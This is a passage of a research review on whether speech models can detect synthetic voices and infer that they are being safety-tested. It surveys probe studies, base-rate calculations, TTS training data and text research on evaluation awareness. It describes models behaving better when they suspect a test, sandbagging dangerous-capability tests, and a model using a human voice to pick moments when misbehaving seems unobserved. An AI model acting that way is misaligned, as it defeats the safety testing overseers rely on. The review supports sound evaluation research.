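A model that judges nearly every voice to be human can still give synthetic voices slightly lower ratings, a difference that would not show up in its verdicts. Ayllon and colleagues therefore compared each model's average rating for human clips with its average for synthetic ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest gap, and Kimi Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the next largest. Most models gave high ratings to both kinds of speech.

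Ayllon and colleagues also turned the ratings into an accuracy score, counting high ratings as "real" and low ones as "synthetic". This score needs careful interpretation, because a model that rated every clip as synthetic would be right about 160 of the 201 clips, or 80%. The results for human speech also rest on only 41 recordings. The clips last from about half a minute to more than three minutes, so the models had much more audio to judge than they would in a five-second safety prompt.

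A model may do better if it can compare two clips directly. In October 2026, *Beyond the Benchmark* tested three human listeners and Gemini 3.5 Flash on pairs of clips, each pairing a real recording with a cloned voice speaking the same words. The clones came from four systems, including Qwen3-TTS, which can copy a voice either from a reference clip with its transcript or from only a compact numerical summary of the voice. The listeners judged 100 pairs per system from recordings of meetings. Gemini judged the same pairs, along with others from acted dialogue, air traffic radio and audiobooks. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the listeners and Gemini mistook the clone for the real recording. Guessing would give 50 percent.

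| Cloning system | Listeners, meetings | Gemini, meetings | Gemini, audiobooks | Gemini, acted dialogue | Gemini, air traffic radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS (voice summary) | 35.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS (clip and transcript) | 27.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Chatterbox | 9.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 26.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| F5-TTS | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

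Gemini scored much better than people at spotting the most convincing clones, but the comparison isn't fair because the listeners heard each pair in random order, whereas the real clip came first in all of Gemini's reported results. A model that tended to name the second clip as the fake would score very well on that test, even if it couldn't hear the difference.

As a check, the researchers also ran every pair in the opposite order. Gemini changed its verdict on up to 43% of pairs, with the highest rate for XTTS-v2 on audiobooks. Gemini judged 74% of those pairs correctly in the first order, but its accuracy over both orders could be from about 53% to 79%, depending on which verdicts changed.

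The results for meetings are more reliable. Even if Gemini had also changed 43% of its verdicts there, always from right to wrong, it would still have been right about two thirds of the time across both orders for every cloning system. The listeners were right 64% and 73% of the time with the two kinds of Qwen3-TTS clone. So Gemini 3.5 Flash does seem to detect a difference that the early Qwen models either didn't detect or couldn't report.

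But Gemini may be relying on background sound rather than the voice. The meeting recordings contain other people talking in the background, and the radio recordings have beeps around each transmission. The clones have neither. Gemini made the fewest mistakes on radio (3.8% on average) and the most on audiobooks (13.2%), which have little background sound. That pattern would fit a model that relies on the surroundings, but nobody tested this, for example by adding meeting noise to the clones.

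The pairs also gave Gemini help that it wouldn't have in a safety test. It could compare two versions of the same sentence, and the prompt specified that exactly one was synthetic. A speech model that receives a single request has no second version to compare it with and no instruction to listen for a synthetic voice.

### Reading Voxtral's activations

Weizman and colleagues used linear probes on Voxtral-mini-3B instead of scoring its written answers, because an untrained model may use "spoof", "fake" or "synthetic" to mean the same thing, and because an equal error rate (EER) requires a graded score for each clip.

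Voxtral has three main parts. A Whisper encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and an adapter shortens the sequence and converts it into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes the result together with the text prompt. Weizman and colleagues froze all three parts, played Voxtral clips from ASVspoof, and asked, "Is this speech spoof or bonafide?"

They recorded the vectors at two points, as they left the adapter and at the last layer of the language model. For each clip, they averaged the vectors over time to get a single vector, *e*. The probe then calculates a score *s* = *w* · *e* + *b*. It multiplies each number in *e* by a weight, adds up the products and shifts the total by a constant. Weizman and colleagues chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training on labelled clips, without changing Voxtral itself. The EERs on the evaluation sets,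 in percent, were:

| Test set | After the adapter | After the language model |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.48 | 7.17 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone codecs | 13.57 | 17.34 |
| ASVspoof 2021, media codecs such as MP3 | 9.64 | 19.20 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.75 | 19.09 |

All of these are far better than chance. The ASVspoof 5 result is the most informative because the evaluation set contains only unfamiliar synthesis methods, so the probe can't have succeeded just by memorising the marks of particular systems. Its EER of 9.75% is lower than those of several well-known open detectors on the same set, but the probe was trained on ASVspoof 5 data and those detectors may not have been.

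A model that nobody trained to detect synthetic speech can still carry this information because its encoder has to recover words from all kinds of voices and recordings. To do so, it has to represent pitch, timing and the spectrum in some detail, and its training doesn't force it to discard everything else. But Weizman and colleagues say that Whisper's training makes it fairly insensitive to codecs and recording channels, and they suspect that it loses some of the finer traces of synthesis as a result.

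They also point out that Voxtral's pretraining data included TTS. This might explain why the activations after the adapter separated human and synthetic speech so clearly on the ASVspoof 5 training set, where all the synthetic speech is TTS. If Voxtral was trained on a lot of synthetic speech, it could have learned to represent it as a distinct kind of sound. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a similar model trained without TTS.

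The probe may use the same shortcuts as detectors. Averaging over time preserves some information about how much of a clip is silent, and silence is a strong cue in ASVspoof 2019. The 5.48% on that set therefore shows that the activations differ between the two groups of files, but the difference may not come entirely from the voices.

A plausible explanation for the higher error rates after the language model is that the model learned to produce text, and the right transcript or translation is usually the same whether a person or a machine speaks the sentence. Because the difference between the voices usually doesn't help with the output, it may be faint by the last layer compared with everything the model represents about the words.

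General speech models also struggle with other fine details of a voice. Ayllon and colleagues asked them whether two clips came from the same speaker, and the best one was right 69% of the time. A small network built for this task reached 89.5%.

However, the probe results don't prove that the language model discards the information. A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum of the activations can separate, so the information could still be there in a more complex form. Weizman and colleagues also took the activations from the last layer, which has to prepare the next piece of text. A middle layer might preserve more about the sound.

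Their fine-tuning experiments show that the language model can at least use this information. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a small number of weights added to the adapter and the language model's attention layers. The EER on ASVspoof 5 was 7.01%, lower than with either probe. It fell to 4.25% when they also trained the encoder's attention layers and added a term to the training objective that pushes the two classes further apart. The trained weights were 1.17% of the model's parameters.

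Weizman and colleagues also trained a version without the language model, in which a small classifier worked directly on the output of the encoder and adapter. This version had an EER of 5.08%. The language model therefore helped slightly once it had been trained for the task, though in the untrained model the information was easier to find before the language model than after it.

### From activations to answers

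A model can represent the difference between real and synthetic speech clearly and still fail when asked about it, because the probe and the model face different tasks. The probe was trained on more than 180,000 labeled ASVspoof 5 clips, so it could learn which direction in the activations corresponds to "synthetic". The model has to make that connection without those labels, so it may register that two voices differ without being able to identify which one is synthetic.

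A strong default answer can also hide a real difference. Suppose a model gives "real" a probability of 90% for human clips and 80% for synthetic ones. It will always answer "real" and seem unable to tell them apart, but someone who compared the probabilities could separate the clips perfectly. Weizman and colleagues score their fine-tuned model this way. They take the average log-probability of the pieces of the word "spoof" and subtract the same average for "bonafide", so it doesn't matter which word the model would have written.

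Hidden differences of this kind probably don't explain Qwen2.5-Omni's failure. If Guo and colleagues calculated AUROC from the model's probabilities rather than its final answers, values of 0.52 and 0.59 mean that those probabilities separate real from fake speech only weakly. The model's internal activations may still differ between the two without affecting its probabilities for the words "real" and "fake", and only a probe would detect that difference.

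The wording of the question can also be a problem. "Bonafide" and "spoof" are technical terms in this field, and a model may not have learned to associate them with the sound of a voice. In tests by Chuchra and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on In-the-Wild ranged from 51% to 66% depending on the prompt. Even the 66% is only slightly better than the 63% a model would get by always answering "real".

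Once a model has been trained for the task, the choice of answer words hardly matters. Weizman and colleagues trained one version of Voxtral to answer "real" or "fake" and another to answer "bonafide" or "spoof". Their equal error rates on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set were 4.47% and 4.46%. A wrong answer from a model without this training is therefore weak evidence that it can't distinguish real from synthetic speech, especially if the researchers tried only one prompt.

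We should combine the two kinds of evidence cautiously because they come from different models. Weizman and colleagues read the activations of a small Voxtral model but didn't score its answers. Ayllon and colleagues scored the answers of a larger Voxtral model, with 24 billion parameters, which wasn't among the three best at separating human from synthetic speech. These results fit the idea that Voxtral's activations contain more information than its answers reveal. A direct test would question and probe the same model on the same clips.

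A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Speech models don't reliably use even the parts of the sound that should matter to their answers. Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 voice systems in situations where the user's tone of voice was relevant. They gave the systems the user's words either as audio or as a transcript and asked people to rate the replies.

Of 15 systems, only four did better with the audio in nine naturalistic scenarios, and ten did worse. In ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better and five did worse. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from the audio in both sets, while nine systems gained in one set and lost in the other. Five of the 15 were cascades or similar modular systems, so we wouldn't expect the audio to help them much, but results were mixed among the other systems too. If models use a hesitant or frightened voice so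 unevenly, we can't assume that they use the faint marks of a TTS system at all.

The prompts in all of these experiments also raised the question of whether the speech was genuine, even when Weizman and colleagues recorded activations. This can't have affected the encoder, which processes only sound, but it may have affected the language model. In a safety test, the prompt is a request for something harmful, and the model has no obvious reason to consider who or what is speaking. The difference between real and synthetic speech could then be harder to detect in the language model's activations, but none of these studies measured this.

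The evidence is thinnest for the voice products people talk to every day. Ayllon and colleagues included GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in their conversation tasks but not in the synthetic-speech task, and none of the studies here tested GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live. Outside researchers can't probe the internals of such models because the companies don't release the weights. Researchers can ask the models questions, but as the Qwen results show, a wrong answer may be poor evidence of what a model has detected.

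## What a synthetic voice says about being tested: base rates and training data

A synthetic voice is evidence of a test only if synthetic voices are more common in tests than among real users, and how likely a test is also depends on how common tests are. On a widely used voice product, tests probably make up a very small share of conversations, so most of the voices that a speech model registers as synthetic would come from real users. A test is more likely when the request also looks like one.

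Developers often use TTS to teach speech models how to answer spoken requests, so a model may respond differently to synthetic and human voices without associating either with testing.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation once we have seen some evidence for it. Here the explanation is that a session is a test, and the evidence is that the model has flagged the voice as synthetic:

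P(test | flag) = P(flag | test) × P(test) ÷ P(flag)

The last term is the share of all sessions that the model flags, rightly or wrongly. This example assumes that the model flags 95% of synthetic speech and wrongly flags 5% of human speech. It also assumes that every test uses TTS, that 1% of real sessions involve a synthetic voice, and that 1 session in 1,000 is a test.

Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are tests, and the model flags 95 of them. Another 999 are real sessions with synthetic voices, and it flags about 949 of those. The other 98,901 are real sessions with human voices, and it wrongly flags about 4,945. So only 95 of roughly 5,989 flagged sessions are tests, or about 1.6%. If 1 session in 10 is a test and the other rates stay the same, about 64% of flagged sessions are tests.

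A model that detected synthetic voices perfectly would raise no false alarms, but it would still flag real users with synthetic voices. The probabilities that a flagged session is a test would rise to about 9% and 92%. The table shows how this probability changes with the share of real sessions that involve a synthetic voice.

| Real sessions with a synthetic voice | 1 in 1,000 is a test, imperfect hearing | 1 in 1,000 is a test, perfect hearing | 1 in 10 is a test, imperfect hearing | 1 in 10 is a test, perfect hearing |
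|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 9% | 64% | 92% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 2% | 53% | 69% |

If a model detected synthetic voices perfectly, flagging a voice as synthetic would multiply the odds of a test by 1 divided by the share of real sessions with synthetic voices. The odds would go up by a factor of 100 if that share were 1%, and by a factor of 20 if it were 5%. The cue can't be stronger than that. Imperfect detection makes it much weaker, and the assumed error rates of 5% may be optimistic for a speech model, since they are about half those of the Voxtral probe that Weizman and colleagues tested on ASVspoof 5.

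It isn't obvious what share of conversations we should assume are tests. Over the lifetime of a popular product, 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. But developers run many of their safety tests before release, when a model has no ordinary users, and the model may not be able to tell from a single conversation whether it has been released. The two rates in the table are only meant to show how much the result depends on this choice.

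### Other clues in the same conversation

The wording of a request adds to the evidence from the voice. Suppose 80% of tests contain a contrived request, such as a one-sentence demand for something illegal with no context, and 2% of real sessions do. If 1 session in 1,000 is a test, such a request on its own raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to about 4%. If the model also flags the voice, the probability rises to about 39%.

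This calculation treats the two clues as independent, but they may not be. People who try to break a model's safeguards with automated scripts might well use TTS. If 30% of the real sessions with contrived requests had synthetic voices, the probability would be about 11% instead of 39%.

Repeated turns in the same voice add much less evidence than a new kind of clue, because the turns aren't independent. A real user who speaks through a device sounds synthetic in every turn, and a microphone that causes one false alarm will probably cause more. At best, hearing the voice for longer corrects the model's mistakes about whether it is synthetic, so the probability of a test can't exceed 9%, which is what it would be if the model made no such mistakes. Treating three flagged turns as independent would wrongly raise the probability from 1.6% to about 81%.

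A human voice can also be evidence that a session is not a test. If 1 session in 10 is a test and all tests use TTS, a session whose voice the model doesn't flag as synthetic has only about a 0.6% chance of being a test. A model that behaved badly only when a test seemed unlikely could therefore use the voice to decide when to do so, even if it could never be confident that it was being tested. Testers can weaken this inference by using human voices in some tests. If a fifth of the tests used them, the chance would rise to about 2.6%.

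### Who sounds synthetic in ordinary use

Some people who can't speak, or whose speech is hard for strangers to understand, talk through a device that uses a synthetic voice to read out what they type or select. A model that treated a synthetic voice as a sign of testing might refuse these people more often or give them more guarded answers, so the association could harm users as well as distort test results.

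If a restaurant uses a speech model to take bookings, some callers may be automated assistants with synthetic voices making real bookings for customers. A traveller's words also reach the model in a synthetic voice when translation software reads them out in another language. Microphones pick up navigation instructions, narrated videos and other synthetic speech that nobody meant the model to answer.

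Other sessions are hard to classify. A company that builds a product on a speech model may use TTS to check that bookings go through. This is a test, but not of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

No developer appears to have published what share of its voice sessions contain synthetic speech, so the 1% in the example could be much too high or too low. The share must also vary between products. It may be tiny for a companion app, but a booking line that mostly serves other companies' agents could get synthetic voices in half its calls. On that line, even detecting synthetic voices perfectly would only double the odds that a call is a test.

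### Synthetic speech in training

Developers have many written requests with good answers but far fewer recordings of people speaking them, so they convert the text to speech. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* that existing methods for training speech models largely copy those for text models by synthesising large speech datasets.

Several technical papers describe how this works for particular models, including *Mini-Omni* (2024), *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025), *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) and *Voxtral* (2025). *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) covers J-Moshi, a Japanese version of Moshi, which is an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Moshi is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. The table compares the synthetic and recorded audio used to train these models.

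| Model | Synthetic speech | Recorded audio |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Over 20,000 hours of dialogue in the last fine-tuning stage | 7 million hours of general audio and 2,000 hours of phone calls in earlier stages |
| J-Moshi-ext | 602 hours of dialogue in fine-tuning | 344 hours of dialogue in fine-tuning |
| Mini-Omni | 1.5 million question-answer pairs | About 8,000 hours of speech recognition data |
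| Megrez-Omni | Instructions from text dialogues | Clips that resemble instructions, taken from speech recognition data |
| Kimi-Audio | User queries in a wide range of voices, from a pool of over 125,000 | Pretraining audio and about 290,000 hours of speech recognition data |
| Voxtral | User messages from text datasets | Questions cut from long recordings |

Alibaba's Qwen models may have had similar training. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) all describe a final phase of training on conversations that include audio, but don't specify whether people or machines spoke the requests.

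Newer full-duplex models also rely on synthetic dialogues. For *PersonaPlex* (2026), language models wrote customer service conversations and other dialogues for training. *DuplexGen* (2026) fine-tuned PersonaPlex on more synthetic dialogues. It rendered each dialogue in ten spoken versions, using TTS for the assistant's side.

According to *DuplexDrama* (2026), most existing TTS dialogue collections contain clean read speech or simple turn-taking. Its own 800 hours of synthetic dialogue add emotion, interruptions and background sounds. If more developers train on data like this, their models will be less likely to associate synthetic speech with a quiet background and flat delivery.

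### When the voice predicts the task

Some training sets use human and synthetic speech for different tasks. In Kimi-Audio's fine-tuning data, most of the recorded speech is for transcription, while the user queries in conversations are generated with TTS. When the instruction to transcribe a human recording is given as audio, it is also in a TTS voice. A model trained this way could learn to expect instructions from synthetic voices and material to work on from human ones.

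When Voxtral's developers used only TTS for the spoken requests in its training data, the model handled human speech poorly, especially accented speech. Its most common mistake was to transcribe a person's question instead of answering it. The developers then added real questions from recordings, with answers written by a text model.

*Voxtral* gives no error rates for this problem and doesn't compare the same words in human and synthetic speech, so unfamiliar accents may explain part of it. Still, it documents a speech model responding differently to human and synthetic voices, though there is no reason to think that the model connected either kind of voice with testing. A benchmark made with TTS would have missed the problem, but the developers still used TTS to make spoken versions of three text benchmarks, covering maths, trivia and general knowledge.

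This use of TTS in fine-tuning may also help explain why Voxtral's activations separate synthetic from human speech. Weizman and colleagues suggested TTS in pretraining instead.

### Refusals learned from synthetic voices

The same could happen with refusals. In some of Moshi's synthetic dialogues, the user asks for something unethical and Moshi refuses. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety methods for speech models, converted written harmful requests to speech with OpenAI's TTS, then used some for safety training and the rest for evaluation. A model that learns to refuse from synthetic requests may refuse less reliably when a person makes the same request. Safety tests that use TTS would then make the model look safer than it is, just as they would if it recognised the test, even though it may have no notion of being tested.

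A model could also learn to treat a synthetic voice as a reason to refuse. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied why text models refuse harmless requests after safety training. They argue that models link refusal to the harmless wording in harmful training examples as well as to the harmful parts. A synthetic voice might trigger refusals in the same way if it were more common in the requests a model learned to refuse than in those it learned to answer. This is conjecture, since Xue and colleagues studied text.

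Using TTS for all requests wouldn't create this imbalance, because the voice would be equally common in both groups, but adding human speech could. Voxtral's developers chose human-spoken questions that could be answered from general knowledge, so probably few were requests a model should refuse. If most refusals in the training data were in the TTS part, the model could have learned to be more careful with synthetic voices. *Voxtral* doesn't report how the refusals were divided, and nobody appears to have tested for this effect.

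Other training choices should make the voice matter less. Voxtral's developers trained it with a reward model that received a transcript instead of the audio, so the same answer to the same words earned the same reward whoever spoke them. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3.5-Omni to answer spoken requests as it answered the same requests in writing. If the model refuses a written request, this training should also teach it to refuse the spoken one, at least in voices like those in training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of input voices so that its behaviour wouldn't vary between speakers.

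Du and colleagues use no spoken instructions in training. They train a text model on 30,000 hours of speech, then add the difference between the weights of the original text model and those of its instruction-tuned version. Any refusals the resulting model has learned come from text, so they can't be tied to a TTS voice in the training examples. The model might still fail to refuse some voices if it doesn't understand them well enough.

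### Could a model learn to link the voice with testing?

A synthetic voice should be at least as strong a sign of training as of testing for a model that learned to converse from synthetic dialogues. In the last stage of Moshi's training, every user voice was synthetic. A model that mistook a test for training might behave better, which would distort the results in much the same way as recognizing the test. But it might also treat synthetic speech as normal and human speech as unusual.

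It is also unclear how a model would learn that testers use TTS. Testers don't normally update a model's weights, so it doesn't learn from the tests. It could learn about the practice from research papers in its text training data, such as those on benchmarks like VoiceBench, but it would then have to connect that written fact with the sound of a voice. It could also learn the link during training if developers reward it for safe answers to spoken prompts that resemble safety tests.

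The case for treating a synthetic voice as a sign of testing is strongest for particular voices. Real users who sound like the test audio limit how much the voice reveals, but there may be far fewer of them than users who sound synthetic. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) trained a model on a large collection of recorded speech, then used one fixed TTS voice for a story test and another for a test of factual knowledge. It also trimmed the silence at the end of each clip. Few real users would produce audio like that.

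Even if only 1 session in 1,000 were a test, hearing a test voice would mean a 91% chance of a test, provided that the model recognised the voice perfectly and only 1 real session in 10,000 sounded like it. If the request were contrived as well, the model could be almost certain. It would need much less confidence than this to change its behaviour if it behaved well whenever there was a modest chance that someone was checking.

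However, a model may have heard synthetic voices mostly in training examples where it only had to be helpful. Kimi-Audio's developers used text datasets with more than 11 million samples as a source of spoken requests, mostly for general instructions, maths and code. After that training, a synthetic voice should suggest an ordinary request far more strongly than a safety test. Some real users also speak with synthetic voices, which makes such a voice an even weaker sign of a test.

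A synthetic voice alone therefore seems too weak a cue to matter much. It could matter more if testers keep reusing a few recognisable voices. But differences between the voices in training and those of real users seem a more likely cause of misleading safety scores, because they can distort scores even if the model can't tell it is being tested.

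## Text studies: what models do when they recognise a test

The concern that a model might behave differently in a test comes from research on text models. Many of these models can tell test material from ordinary use better than chance, at least when asked. Researchers have made models refuse more or fewer harmful requests by changing the internal activity linked to being tested. But whether refusals rise or fall differs between models, and some of the change may have nothing to do with recognising a test.

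### Asking models to spot a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and ordinary use. Each group was half chats and half agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. Nine models read each transcript and answered five differently worded questions about whether it came from a test.

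The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83 overall for telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on agentic tasks. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for two human reviewers. The chat scores are the better guide to spoken safety prompts, because agentic transcripts contain extra clues such as fake web pages. Models also mentioned formatting as a clue, and the strongest ones named specific benchmarks.

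All nine models labelled transcripts as tests too often, even though half really were tests. The calculations in the previous section assumed a model that weighs evidence correctly, but one that is too quick to label something a test might act on a cue as weak as a synthetic voice.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with newer benchmarks and more varied examples of ordinary use. It works like this:

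1. The model reads one of 746 transcripts, of which 413 come from tests and 333 from ordinary use.
2. It answers up to five closed questions. One asks whether the main purpose of the exchange is to get a useful output or to evaluate the model.
3. Each answer that points to a test counts as 1 and each other answer as 0. The average is the transcript's score, so four "test" answers out of five give 0.8.
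4. The scores of all the transcripts together give the model's AUROC.

Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well for one model may be nearly useless for another. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. A single model can also give conflicting answers. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation for an exchange, but did so about 90% of the time or more when asked about its origin.

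Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious. If this raises the scores of all transcripts equally, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But the AUROC can be wrong if the question mostly affects ambiguous transcripts.

The 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the older transcripts and 0.76 on the newer ones.

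Transcripts also reveal which model wrote the answers, and this is part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding sessions from ordinary use, with the same six models as the assistants. The average score was 0.41 for sessions with Claude Opus, 0.53 for those with GPT models and 0.60 for those with Gemini models. None of the sessions was a test, so these averages should have been about the same. Which model wrote the answers explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, mostly through its writing style.

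The effect of writing style is probably the closest thing in the text studies to the effect of a synthetic voice. Style indicates who produced the answers but not why someone asked for them, yet it affected whether models suspected a test. A synthetic voice might have a similar effect, even when a real user is speaking through it.

Neither study measured whether models think about tests without being asked. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, reasoning that a model is unlikely to recognise a test spontaneously if it can't do so when asked.

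### What models register without writing it down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Such remarks are called verbalised evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares them with what models represent internally, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

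They started with 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts across all pairs and used the resulting direction as a linear probe, measuring how far the activations for other prompts lay along it. At the best layer, the probe separated real user messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

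However, the models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model to the honesty questions and had another model score them for evaluation awareness, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. It rated at least 93.9% of each model's responses as showing no sign of awareness. The probe was also little help in predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. For four of the six models, its strongest correlation with such remarks was no higher than that of a random direction.

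Other work from 2026 also finds few such remarks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed evaluation awareness in less than 5% of responses under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models showed it extremely rarely when tested on whether they exploit loopholes in their instructions, but says that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

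Counting only a model's spontaneous remarks about being evaluated can make a more aware model look less aware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that were described in one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model brought up being evaluated on its own fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

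Mentioning evaluation very often also causes problems. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from another part of Anthropic's reporting in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

To study test awareness that a model doesn't put into words, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They first trained it on more than 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that do this. Further training taught Qwen to add the sign to its own answers without mentioning tests in its reasoning.

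The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 14.8% of answers to real user messages and 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the instructions also said that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%, so the sign seems to track the idea of being tested.

The sign may miss some suspicion of safety tests, though. Before this training, Qwen mentioned someone's intention to test it in 14% of sampled HarmBench responses, more often than the trained model later used the sign.

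Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether existing tools could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes, 22 measures of which words the activations pointed towards, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. None of them predicted it reliably. A probe that separates two large groups of prompts can therefore still fail to show whether a model suspects a test in a particular conversation.

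### Format, context and model size

Benchmark questions also look different from user messages. A probe that seems to detect awareness of a test may instead be detecting multiple-choice options, much as some detectors of synthetic speech turned out to rely on the length of the silence in a recording.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions and user messages, had learned to detect format. When another model rewrote user messages in the style of benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of a set of conversational test items as tests.

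A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and recognised all the conversational test items. This suggests that the activations carry information about more than the prompt's format. However, the conversational items all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they asked models directly. The best of 37 open models had an AUROC of 0.714 on chats from the Needham collection. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, the highest AUROC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the chats did no better than chance.

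But Nayan and colleagues also found information that survived rewording. When they rewrote questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, one Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original questions still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the probe did not simply depend on format, although it may have used the subject of the questions, which rewriting preserves.

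Larger models seem to rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), six small models had to classify prompts as tests or ordinary use and explain their choice. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial details such as made-up websites accounted for over 90% of the reasons they gave. In models with about 12 billion or more, this fell to about 60%, and another 35% or so came from recognising a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

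The explanations may not match how the models decided, but a second method supported the same conclusion. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the verdict. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

The shift matters here because voice quality, like format, is a surface cue. If a small model had learned to link synthetic voices with tests, the voice might determine whether it classified a request as a test, and a human recording could prevent it from recognising one. A larger model would be more likely to combine the voice with the content and purpose of the request, so changing the voice alone might make little difference.

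On the other hand, a larger model is more likely to have learned that researchers use TTS to make test prompts, and to apply this to audio input. In larger models, a synthetic voice could therefore act less as an automatic trigger and more as evidence of a test. This is conjecture, and all the models that Singh and Chaudhary tested are small by current standards.

### How recognition distorts a result

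A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because it expects someone to check its answers, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real and no one can be harmed. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests when it thinks they are real, but only 2% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 60% of test conversations and 5% of ordinary ones. The test would then measure a compliance rate of 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The rate in ordinary use would be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%, almost twice as high.

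If the model instead complied with 20% of harmful requests when it suspected a test, the test would measure 16% while the true rate would be 10.5%, making the model look more dangerous than it is.

A synthetic voice would add only part of this error. If it raised the share of test conversations in which the first model was suspicious from 60% to 70%, the measured rate would fall from 5.2% to 4.4%. The effect is the increase in suspicion multiplied by the difference in behaviour, so it's small if either is small.

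Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous skills. A model might be able to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks but complete only 10% when it suspects a test. If it were suspicious 60% of the time, it would score 22%, and developers could then release it with weaker safeguards than its abilities require.

A model's behaviour may shift in different directions depending on the purpose it infers for the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness covers several interpretations of a test, which affect behaviour differently. Its subtitle, "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance", suggests that a model is more likely to comply if it interprets the test as a measure of its abilities.

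### Changing awareness to see what happens to behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying so to one of its tasks. In almost all models, the note reduced the bias and increased mentions of being evaluated. *Value Leakage* takes this as a sign that the models hadn't already suspected a test, since the note would otherwise have had no effect. The models might have had a weaker suspicion, but the result shows that models can behave better when told about a test.

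The pattern is less clear for harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models HarmBench requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, and with 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told the situation was real. Models may simply become more cautious when an introduction emphasises that their answer matters.

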